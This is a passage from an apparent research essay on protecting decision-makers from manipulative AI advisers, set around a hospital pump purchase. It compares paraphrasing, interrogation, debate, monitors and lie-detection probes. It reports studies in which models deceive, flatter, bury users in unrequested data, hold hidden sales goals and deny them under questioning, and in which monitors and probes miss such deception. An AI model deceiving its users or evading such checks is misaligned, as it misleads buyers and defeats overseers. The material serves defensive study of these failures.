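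This difficulty became clear in research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the result. The debaters keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that, in experiments where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that even an expert opponent couldn't find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

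*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a dishonest debater can make a false step hard to find. A fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that each interval contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number, and that may be beyond any computer. An inquirer that must point to a specific false step would lose this argument despite knowing that the conclusion is wrong.

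Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It earns a reward for getting the direction right, and a larger one when the estimator is further off.

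Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. The conclusion then fails, even though every subclaim is probably true. If the prover challenges a subclaim, it will usually turn out to be true, but the prover gains little because the estimator had already given it a 90% chance of being true, only 10 points too low.

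The proof that honest debaters can win depends on two main assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim that it relies on, and its argument must be stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

An argument with a small ρ is robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ can be as high as 10, so a 2% doubt about each subclaim can become a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

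The second assumption matters only for accepting true arguments. An unstable argument loses on average whether it is true or false, so an inquirer built this way would reject some sound advice. It might reject the 40-step cost calculation even if every step were right.

Other limits make the method hard to apply to inquiry. The guarantee applies to average rewards in training, not to the verdict on every question. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover and access to the same abilities, so the proof doesn't cover a much weaker trusted inquirer. Each additional subclaim per stage multiplies the estimator's work by more than eight.

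The result is purely theoretical so far. The July 2026 version uses a corrected definition of stability, after an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the approach works when language models debate messy, real questions.

### Standing questions, shared files and a second advocate

An inquirer can't ask about a fact it has never thought of, so an operator could give it a fixed list of questions for every important recommendation. For the pump, the list might include "Has there been a recall?", "What did the unfavourable tests show?" and "What would change this advice?" Tarsney discusses two broader questions that Evans and colleagues suggested in 2021. The first is whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. The second is "Would an impartial auditor judge that your last statement was misleading?"

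Tarsney thinks such questions are useful but not enough. People often can't ask follow-up questions, for example when they read an advertisement. Some won't think of the right ones, and a capable AI may discourage them from asking or find a misleading answer that isn't strictly false. An inquirer with a fixed list of questions removes most of these problems because it asks every time, whether or not the user trusts the assistant. But the assistant can still give misleading answers that aren't strictly false. For example, if it already has new safety data, it can say "New safety data would change this advice", which is true but useless to the user.

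Disclosure theory offers some support for standing questions, because they make silence more suspicious, but their effect on manipulative AI advice is untested. Their value also depends on which questions are on the list. For example, a question about recalls won't reveal that the manufacturer is about to go out of business.

Giving the inquirer the assistant's files has better support. It removes the doubt about whether the assistant has the recall record, and it lets the inquirer find the five other timings. But access isn't sufficient. Li and colleagues found that even the large model missed about a quarter of the misleading previews when it had the full article. An assistant's files could also be far longer than a news article, and the important line could be anywhere in them.

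A third option is to have another system argue for pump B. Dassanayake and colleagues similarly suggest that employees could learn to ask for the other side of an argument. An advocate for pump B has a reason to search for a recall of pump A and to mention the hospitals that found no gain, so the inquirer doesn't have to think of every possible omission itself.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that if the people supplying verifiable information have sufficiently opposed interests, the listener may need little or no prior knowledge and little skill at seeing through them. Without such opposition, this kind of competition generally isn't enough for a naive or poorly informed listener.

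Two copies of one model may not be opposed in the required sense, particularly if they share a hidden goal. Even real opponents can share an interest. If the hospital's old pumps will last another five years, neither the advocate for pump A nor the advocate for pump B has any reason to say so. A third advocate could argue for buying nothing, but only if someone realises that this is an option.

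## Can the questioned system win over its questioner?

Standing questions and rival advocates both let AI advisers say more, and each answer is another chance to persuade. A pump buyer who asks "Are you sure about 1 in 500?" may get a correction, or may get more arguments for pump A.

### Consultants who asked for justification

Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied this question at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh recounts in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and categorised the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

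When consultants asked for justification or challenged an answer, GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation. It first added supporting statistics and information. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. It then used a wider mix of appeals, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

The paper lists 14 tactics under the three headings of Aristotle's rhetoric:

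- Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for errors while treating them as minor, displaying calculations, and blaming the user for not supplying data.
- Appeals to logic (logos) included precise-looking figures and comparisons that supported the original answer.
- Appeals to emotion (pathos) included praising the user's input, copying the user's language, and writing "we" as if the two were partners.

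MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested. A buyer who asks for one source could get ten new claims to check. This may be the most worrying tactic for inquiry, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tend to persuade more.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may respond differently. The researchers observed the conversations but didn't vary how hard the consultants pushed, so those who pushed hardest may have been the ones with the most debatable answers. The writer Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and points out that a business student might also defend a recommendation when challenged. The list of tactics can't be used to tell a stubborn defence of a bad answer from a fair defence of a good one. It also covers only what GPT-4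 wrote and doesn't measure how many consultants changed their minds.

The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and companies to run separate "judge agents" that criticise the model's output. An inquirer is much like a judge agent. Fatigue and flattery don't affect it in the way they might affect a person, but the system it questions can still persuade it. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models change their positions over several turns of persuasion, and reports a trend towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement, in newer models.

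### One adviser or two

Researchers have used "consultancy" experiments to study how easily an adviser can mislead a judge. The judge questions a single adviser, who knows more about the subject and argues for the wrong answer about half the time. Debate adds a second adviser, who argues for the opposing answer.

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people play every role. Judges answered questions about stories that only the consultants and debaters could read. They were right 74% of the time with one consultant and 84% with two debaters.

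The 74% is an average over honest and dishonest consultants. Suppose, for illustration, that judges sided with honest consultants 90% of the time. To average 74%, they would have to reject the dishonest ones only 58% of the time:

(90% + 58%) / 2 = 74%

A buyer whose adviser is dishonest faces the second figure, not the average.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the advisers on a similar task. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker model judges, and consultancy helped both groups less.

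Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped where the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

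These questions had agreed answers, and few people feel strongly about them. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did, and people with mainstream views gained more than sceptics. A hospital buyer who already prefers one manufacturer may likewise gain less from hearing both sides.

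Inquiry is structured like consultancy, since one system answers all the questions. That is a reason to expect it to do worse than debate, unless the inquirer has evidence besides the answers. Even the judges in the story-reading experiments had some, because advisers could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

### Two suspects and no records

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested questioners who had almost nothing but the answers to rely on. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game in which they questioned two AI agents about an invented crime, such as the misuse of an email account. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1. One had instructions to tell the truth, while the other had permission to deceive. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

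Over 415 completed games, players chose correctly 56.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then tested whether simple rules based on the agents' style could do better.

| Who or what chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| All players | 56.6% |
| Players who used all eight questions | 56.4% |
| Players who made a direct accusation | 50.6% |
| Players who made no accusation | 60.2% |
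| Players who asked about specific facts of the case | 52.8% |
| Players who didn't | 59.5% |
| A rule that picks the agent with shorter answers | 60.8% |
| A statistical classifier that uses four features of style | 75.6% |

Asking more questions didn't help. Accusations were associated with lower accuracy, perhaps because they gave the deceptive agent a chance to deny them convincingly. But players who were already stuck may also have been more likely to accuse. With this many games, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

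The classifier's score shows that the answers did contain a clue. The deceptive agent answered the player with a question about three times as often as the honest one, and it hedged in 29.8% of its replies, compared with 16.6% for the honest agent. The classifier had an advantage over the players because it had learned from other games with the same model and the same three cases. An operator can't count on these habits to reveal deception by a different model giving advice about pumps.

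In Khan and colleagues' debates, people also had two AI advisers, one of whom argued for a falsehood, and they were right 88% of the time. The tasks differ in many ways, so the gap has no single explanation, but two differences probably matter. The agents in the game couldn't see or rebut each other's answers, and the players had only a short case file to consult. Asking an agent what it was doing at 8:45 p.m. achieves little if the player can't check the answer against the access log.

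### Denials that hold up

An inquirer might also ask about motives, such as whether anyone benefits if the hospital buys pump A. An assistant that is hiding a commission has an obvious reason to say no, and some models keep up such deception under further questioning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, questioned models that had schemed against their users or developers in its tests. It reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 maintained the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

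In a later experiment with even firmer denials, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny doing so. The goal was active only when the model's instructions marked the customer as an enterprise client. The model recommended Bird Labs to these customers in 158 of 159 test questions about chips, and never recommended it to free users.

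The researchers then had the model interrogated in three rounds of questions. The interrogator was either a fixed script or a language model (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5) instructed to press for the truth. The questioned model denied having a hidden goal in all 92 valid interrogations with the enterprise setting and in all 90 with the free setting, where the denial was true.

Since the model gave the same denial whether or not it had the goal, the denial told the interrogator nothing. In symbols, if G means that the goal is active and D that the model denies it:

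P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / [P(D | G) P(G) + P(D | not G) P(not G)]

When both denial rates are 1, the right-hand side reduces to P(G), the probability before anyone asked. An inquirer that thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden goal should still think so after three rounds of denials. If the denials lower that estimate, the questioning has left the inquirer worse off.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to deny its goal, so its perfect record is weak evidence of how often ordinary models would do the same. It does show that a model can withstand questioning of this kind, and that an operator can't treat a consistent denial as proof that the model has no such goal.

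### Reading the model instead of its answer

A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a model is stating something it believes to be false. It reads the model's internal activity, the numbers computed as the model processes text, so it provides evidence that the model doesn't choose to give. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts. To test a denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's internal activity after the answers "Yes" and "No".

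On the Bird Labs model, the probe gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.7% of the time. It caught 94% of the lies at a threshold that wrongly flagged about 2% of honest denials. The interrogators, by contrast, never got a confession. The interrogations and the probe tests used separate questions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can contain useful evidence of lying that its answers don't reveal.

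The probe did less well on seven other models with hidden behaviours, which came from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*. Across all eight, the share of lies it caught with about 2% false alarms ranged from 5% to 94%, with a median of 40%. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's denials are lies. At the median catch rate, the share of flagged denials that are lies would be:

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.51

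About half of the flags would then be correct, so a flag would be a good reason to open the files but not to accuse anyone.

Cooney and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion with earlier methods. Two types of probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. The later probes used far more training data, and some had a more complex design, so detection may still be improving.

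A simpler measurement did almost as well as the new probe. It compared how likely the model was to answer "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it had responded truthfully, regardless of which answer it gave. Its median score for telling lies from honest denials was 0.91, the same as the probe's. Asking the follow-up question therefore helped detect lies, even though the model's stated answer did not.

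Cooney and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 Pro read the models' written reasoning, which an ordinary user might not see. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. The written reasoning is also still output from the model under suspicion.

Internal readings may also respond to something that usually accompanies truth rather than to truth itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, so a probe that had learned to detect obedience would rate the wrong answer as the true one. Each of the eight failed at least one of three such tests, though a new probe passed them all.

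A sincere error is even harder to catch. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), one probe had a detection rate of 100% for a model trained to lie, but 0% for a model trained to believe its own justifications. If the pump assistant has learned "1 in 500" from a sales brochure, a perfect lie detector will find nothing wrong, but the test report will still give 1 in 50.

Probes like those of Hollinsworth and colleagues aren't designed to catch misleading true statements either, so they would miss the selective set-up figure. They also require access to the model's internals. An operator that runs an open model has this access, but a hospital that rents a closed one over the internet usually doesn't.

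### When the inquirer is a copy

A copy of the assistant can understand every answer, but it may agree with the assistant for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

The most ordinary reason an assistant might win over a copy of itself is that they share the same taste. The assistant writes the argument that its training makes likely, and the same training shapes what the copy finds convincing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models can rate their own text above text that people consider equally good. That bias would favour the assistant even if neither copy had a hidden goal.

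The errors that a copy shares with the assistant can greatly reduce what it catches. Suppose that an independent inquirer would catch 80% of an assistant's false claims. A copy might automatically accept 60% of them and catch 80% of the rest. Its overall catch rate would be:

0.4 × 0.8 = 32%

Running the copy several times and taking a vote wouldn't recover the shared mistakes, since every run starts with the same belief.

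Different models can also share a blind spot. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on 90 politically sensitive questions about which models developed in China often give false answers. They considered an operator who has access only to such models and whose monitors would not flag the falsehoods. They labelled the answers with Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship. Choosing an inquirer from another developer can therefore help, but only if its training differs on the subject. Two models from different developers could make the same error about infusion pumps if both learned about them from the same brochures.

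A shared hidden goal is more serious, because a copy of the assistant acting as questioner could approve a weak answer without any secret arrangement between them. Having the copy argue the other side, as in debate, gives it a reason to look for faults, provided it pursues that role. Operators can't confirm that it does by asking the copy, for the same reason that they can't determine the assistant's motives by asking the assistant.

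### Evidence the assistant did not write

These problems have a common remedy, which is for the inquirer to judge each claim by evidence that the assistant didn't write. The inquirer can use the assistant's answer to decide where to look, but should base the verdict on what they find there.

If the assistant answers a question about "1 in 500" with 400 words on the pump's engineering and the name of a test report, the inquirer should ignore the engineering and open the report. The report gives the figure as 1 in 50, which doesn't depend on how well the assistant writes.

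In *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control*, Pramod, Khoriaty and colleagues (2026) found that having a trusted model question an agent's suspicious actions improved safety, even when the judge was given no answer to read.

For advice, discarding every answer would go too far, because an honest assistant may have an explanation that matters. Perhaps the report's 1 in 50 failure rate includes pumps that staff had dropped, and only 1 in 500 failed in normal use. The inquirer can treat this as a new claim and look in the report for the number of dropped pumps, so that the explanation affects the outcome only through something the inquirer can check. If the number isn't there, the inquirer can pass on the 1 in 50 figure and note that the assistant disputes it.

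The same approach limits the flood of material that the BCG consultants received. The inquirer can ask for a document and a page number instead of a defence, and the operator can cap the length of the reply. The buyer needs to see only the verdict and the source. If the exchange behind them stays private, any flattery in it reaches only the inquirer.

An operator has to make sure that evidence is independent of the assistant and its sources. A summary in the hospital's files is no check on the assistant if the assistant wrote it, and a supplier's web page may repeat the brochure that misled the assistant. The inquirer also needs to search for documents itself, or the assistant will control the verdict by choosing what the inquirer reads.

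The inquirer may find no outside evidence that settles a value judgement or an argument too long to check. It should then tell the buyer that it has only the assistant's word, because a confident verdict would mostly reflect how persuasive the assistant had been.

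## What do the two achieve together, and at what cost?

Using both defences should protect the buyer better than using either alone, though perhaps not by much. A paraphraser can remove a compliment, which an inquirer that relies on outside evidence has no reason to do. The paraphraser has to keep pump A's failure rate, but the inquirer can correct it. In the earlier invented example, the message made the buyer 70 percentage points too confident in pump A, 10 because of style and 60 because of content. If paraphrasing removed the style part and inquiry cut the content part by a third, roughly what an instruction to be accurate achieved in Costello and colleagues' experiment, the two would remove 30 points and leave 40.

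### What each defence covers

In this table, "predicted" means that only argument supports the expectation, and "indirect evidence" means that experiments on something similar support it. No cell is labelled "tested", which would require an experiment that put the defence between a manipulative adviser and a person making a decision.

| Type of manipulation | Paraphrasing | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
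| Threats and bribes | Little help (predicted) | Little help, and may confirm that a threat is real (predicted) |
| Non-rational persuasion through tone | Helps (indirect evidence) | Little help (predicted) |
| Non-rational persuasion through claims, such as a deadline | Little help (predicted) | Helps if the claim is false (predicted) |
| Rational persuasion | Little help (indirect evidence) | Little help if the reasons are sound (indirect evidence) |
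| Explicit deception | Little help (predicted) | Helps (indirect evidence) |
| Implicit deception | Little help (predicted) | Helps if the inquirer has the files or asks the right question (indirect evidence) |

A monitor is better suited than either defence to catching threats and bribes. Dassanayake and colleagues also propose "memory sanitisation", in which a trusted system deletes personal details from the assistant's memory. An assistant that doesn't know about a buyer's debts can't easily tailor a bribe to them. But the trusted system will sometimes delete details the assistant needs to give good advice.

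Both defences also miss an omission nobody suspects if neither the inquirer's standing questions nor its files cover it. For example, an AI might leave out that special tubing doubles pump A's running costs.

One-sided argument may be the most troublesome of these gaps. An assistant could give six sound reasons to buy pump A and none to buy pump B. Each reason would pass inquiry, and the paraphraser would restate all six in neutral language. The result would look like an independent assessment, so the two defences could make the advice more convincing. An operator could reduce this risk by telling the buyer what the inquirer did and didn't check, for example that it checked the failure rate but didn't compare pump A with pump B.

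### Which should run first

Suppose the paraphraser goes first and shortens the pump message to "The assistant recommends pump A, which rarely fails and is quicker to set up." This removes the flattery, but also most of what an inquirer could use. A test report can clearly contradict "1 in 500" but not "rarely", since some people would call 1 in 50 rare. The paraphrase also omits "at one hospital", which should prompt a question about other hospitals. If the assistant had named a source, a careless paraphraser might have dropped that too.

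A paraphraser that drops hedges is a particular problem for honest assistants. An assistant might write, "Some hospitals may save time on set-up." If the paraphraser turns this into "Hospitals save time on set-up", the inquirer will look for evidence of a general saving, find none, and block a claim the assistant never made.

If the inquirer goes first, it sees the original figures, sources and hedges. But then nothing checks the final rewording. The inquirer might add that five other hospitals found no gain, and the paraphraser might then shorten the sentence to "Results on set-up time vary."

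The best arrangement is probably to question the original message, paraphrase what survives, and then check the paraphrase against the approved claims. The entailment test described earlier could do this for the claims that matter most, and a simple program could confirm that every approved figure is still there. If the paraphrase keeps failing, the operator can send the approved claims as a plain list. With access to the pump files, the result might be:

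> The assistant recommends pump A. According to the test report, 1 in 50 of these pumps fails in a year, not 1 in 500 as the assistant had said. Nurses at one hospital set up pump A 40% faster than their old pump, but five other hospitals found no gain. The manufacturer recalled pump A last spring because of a faulty alarm.

It helps the buyer to notice that the recommendation now looks odd next to the facts. But this is the best case, in which the inquirer has the files. Without them, it might have to let the 40% figure through and would probably miss the recall, and the message would sound just as calm.

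### When a monitor chooses the messages

Because questioning every claim takes a lot of resources, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a monitor to select suspect messages for inquiry. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well a monitor works in live conversations. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring one brand, in 10 of its 28 replies. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked every exchange for these tactics.

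On average, the monitor missed 1.3 of the 10 scripted replies and flagged 4.4 of the 18 others. It agreed with the script about 80% of the time, down from 92% in the trial the researchers used to select it. Some of the disagreements may not be monitor errors, since human coders found the intended manipulation in only 88% of a sample of scripted replies.

If 10% of messages were manipulative, a monitor with these error rates would send 31% of all messages to the second system, and 28% of those would be manipulative. The operator would avoid more than two-thirds of the questioning needed to check every message, but 13% of the manipulative messages would reach the reader unchanged.

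The errors of the two systems also combine. If the monitor flags 87% of the messages with false claims and inquiry then catches 80% of those claims, the overall catch rate is:

0.87 × 0.80 = 70%

That is optimistic for deception, because the monitor can't detect from the text that "1 in 500" is wrong. If it flagged only 20% of such messages, the overall rate would be 16%. A monitor that looks only for suspicious language is therefore a poor way to choose messages for inquiry.

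A message that the defences miss may do more harm than it would have done without them. Its flattery and pressure are intact, and a buyer who knows that the operator filters messages may be less careful.

An operator could instead choose which messages to question by what is at stake. It would question every recommendation to buy medical equipment, however harmless it sounded, and paraphrase all messages, since paraphrasing costs less to run. The operator should also question a random sample of the messages that the monitor passes. In the example above, about 1.8% of those are manipulative, so a sample of 500 should contain about nine, enough for a rough estimate of what the monitor misses.

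### Errors that the paraphraser adds

The discussion so far has mostly assumed a reliable paraphraser, but real models often change what a text claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. It looked for conclusions that the models had broadened by dropping a quantity, moving a finding from the past to the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

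DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B over-generalised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. The Claude models did best, at no more than 20%. Over-general conclusions were more common with an instruction to be accurate than with a simple request for a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

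A paraphraser should make fewer of these errors than a summariser, because it doesn't have to leave anything out. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But one error in the pump message would matter a great deal. If "nurses at one hospital set it up 40% faster" becomes "nurses set up pump A 40% faster", the paraphraser has turned a true but selective statement into a false one.

A model asked for very light edits can still change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the advantages. It still concluded that America wasn't ready, but removed "perhaps". The models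 had received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged them to change more than the grammar.

Paraphrasing may be especially likely to remove hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "possibly" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The comparison can't show that the models caused the drop, but we would expect one if models remove hedges.

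Rewording also changes the impression a text makes. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write paragraphs about political issues with and without AI. Other people then rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing which paragraphs had been written with AI. With AI, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry.

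These averages include cases where the AI had only a rating or a few notes to work from. When it was told to rewrite a full paragraph, ratings still shifted by an average of 4.8 points across 20 qualities. In a later experiment that started from notes, telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce its tendency to make that position look more extreme. Generating several versions and using trained scoring models to choose the closest one cut that tendency by 55%. A paraphraser could use the same method, but it would have to write several drafts.

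The most worrying result for paraphrasing comes from an experiment with 7,996 readers, in which AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed this least. These AIs were writing assistants, though, whereas a paraphraser would have instructions to make the text less persuasive. Pauli and colleagues found that neutral paraphrases usually do sound less persuasive. But since rewording can move readers in either direction, an operator should measure its effect on people before relying on it.

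### Delay, expense and real emergencies

Using both defences on a message with two load-bearing claims would take roughly 12 calls to a model, on top of the one that wrote the message. The inquirer makes one call to split the message and another to choose the claims. Each claim then needs four calls, for a question, an answer, a search and a verdict. Rewording the message and checking the result takes the last two. If each call takes three seconds and the two claims are checked at the same time, the buyer waits an extra 24 seconds.

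That is a small burden for a hospital buying hundreds of pumps, but it would be annoying in a casual chat. Blocking true claims may be the larger drawback, because most of the claims an inquirer blocks can be true when the adviser is usually accurate, as the earlier calculations showed.

Paraphrasing can also remove emphasis that the reader needs. Suppose the assistant writes, "Stop using pump A now! Its alarm failed twice this morning." A paraphraser might produce "The assistant recommends discontinuing pump A following two alarm failures." The paraphrase has nearly the same content, but a busy nurse may put off acting on it. The original isn't manipulative, because its urgency matches the facts.

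An operator could let urgent safety warnings through unchanged, but a manipulative assistant could then disguise a sales pitch as a warning. A better rule might be to immediately deliver any warning to stop or wait and check it afterwards, but to check an urgent request to buy before delivering it. Stopping can also do harm, for instance if the ward has no other pump, so the warning should go to someone who can judge that risk.

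### Labelling the text instead

Labels avoid the paraphraser's errors because they leave the message as it is. The best-supported example is DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues tested. After the third reply, people saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. Tags then marked each suspect reply, and people could click on a reply to read the explanation. Beliefs shifted by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, which is the 78% reduction mentioned earlier.

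However, the labels were unrealistically good. The chatbot had to choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't supply. When the researchers tried a classifier that read only the text, its agreement with human annotators was close to chance (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

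Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether labels would also discourage people from following good advice. The experiment covered only one conversation, and the participants made no actual decision. Their intention to follow the advice fell by about half a standard deviation, less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics did.

AI Watchdog is a useful complement because its labels came from a working classifier and the researchers recorded people's choices. People who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% among people who saw no warnings. Those who had to respond to each warning in writing followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the group without warnings. Each group had only 30 people, and the choices were hypothetical.

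About a third of the warnings in the successful group appeared on replies with no scripted manipulation. The warnings still helped, but people who see so many false alarms could learn to ignore them or to distrust honest advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't test an honest chatbot.

Such labels may not help against a plain falsehood. "Appeal to fear" describes how a sentence works on readers, but no similar label would show that 1 in 500 should be 1 in 50. A general warning might prompt people to check, but DISARM's users asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages. In the AI Watchdog experiment, half of the people without warnings chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings. However, participants could look up both hotels on Google, while a pump buyer without the test report has no source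 to check.

An inquirer's annotation, such as "The test report gives 1 in 50", would help this buyer more, so inquiry and labelling work well together. The buyer would see the evidence beside the original message, with any warranted urgency intact. The flattery would also remain, but a button could show a plain version to anyone who wanted one.

### Listing fallacies before rewriting

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes BRIES, a system that combines detection and rewriting in another way. One model lists the fallacies in a text, and a second rewrites the text to correct them, with instructions to keep all the original information.

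A list of fallacies could help a paraphraser know what to remove, but removing fallacies can conflict with preserving content. "Nine in ten hospitals have switched, so you should too" is an appeal to popularity. The paraphraser can remove "so you should too", but it has to keep the "nine in ten", which may be what sways the reader. The list doesn't help with a false figure such as "1 in 500", because that isn't a fallacy.

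The system also depends on the first model's list. The models the researchers tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were good at finding appeals to authority and fear but poor at finding red herrings, which draw attention away from the issue. Several scored below 0.20 for red herrings on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. This is a serious weakness if manipulative assistants often distract people from drawbacks, as they did in Sabour and colleagues' experiment.

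Volkova and colleagues used artificial examples of persuasion and judged the rewrites with automatic measures of qualities such as sentiment and emotion. No people read the rewritten texts, so the study can't show whether they were less persuasive.

### A test of both defences

The three-group experiment described earlier would measure what a paraphraser achieves. To compare the two defences, researchers could randomly assign each person to no defence, paraphrasing, inquiry or both, and separately to one of six kinds of advice. Each person would then choose a product to keep. The researchers would have measured the products' qualities beforehand, so they would know which claims were false and which choice was best.

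| Advice | Result that would support the predictions |
|---|---|
| Honest and complete, with some urgent warnings | Neither defence makes choices worse |
| Accurate facts with flattery and pressure | Paraphrasing helps, inquiry doesn't |
| A false figure in plain prose | Inquiry helps, paraphrasing doesn't |
| A missing fact in plain prose | Inquiry helps mainly when the inquirer has the files |
| Sound reasons for one product only | Neither helps |
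| A small bonus for choosing the worse product | Neither helps |

The honest advice is as important as the manipulation, because a defence that blocked everything would look excellent if tested only on manipulation. The researchers should record people's beliefs, their choices and how long they waited. Measuring only beliefs could be misleading, since AI Watchdog's warnings changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation. Another group could see the original text with labels.

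Measuring choices takes more people than measuring beliefs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad choices from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

With 24 groups, that is about 9,200 people. Testing whether the defences help or hinder each other would require comparing the effect of inquiry with and without paraphrasing. Detecting a 10-point difference between those effects takes about twice as many people, or 18,400. That is a large sample, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people for their 2025 experiments.

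Some manipulation would be unethical to test this way. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that another AI system could stand in for the person in tests of blackmail, bribery and coercion, although a model's reaction to blackmail may reveal little about how a frightened employee would react. They also note that people are harder to persuade when they know a study is about manipulation, so researchers would have to withhold some details until the end.

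The hardest part may be finding an assistant that deceives in a realistic way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons:

- The model may be acting on a reflex. If training has taught it to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appears, it may have no aim of making anyone believe them.
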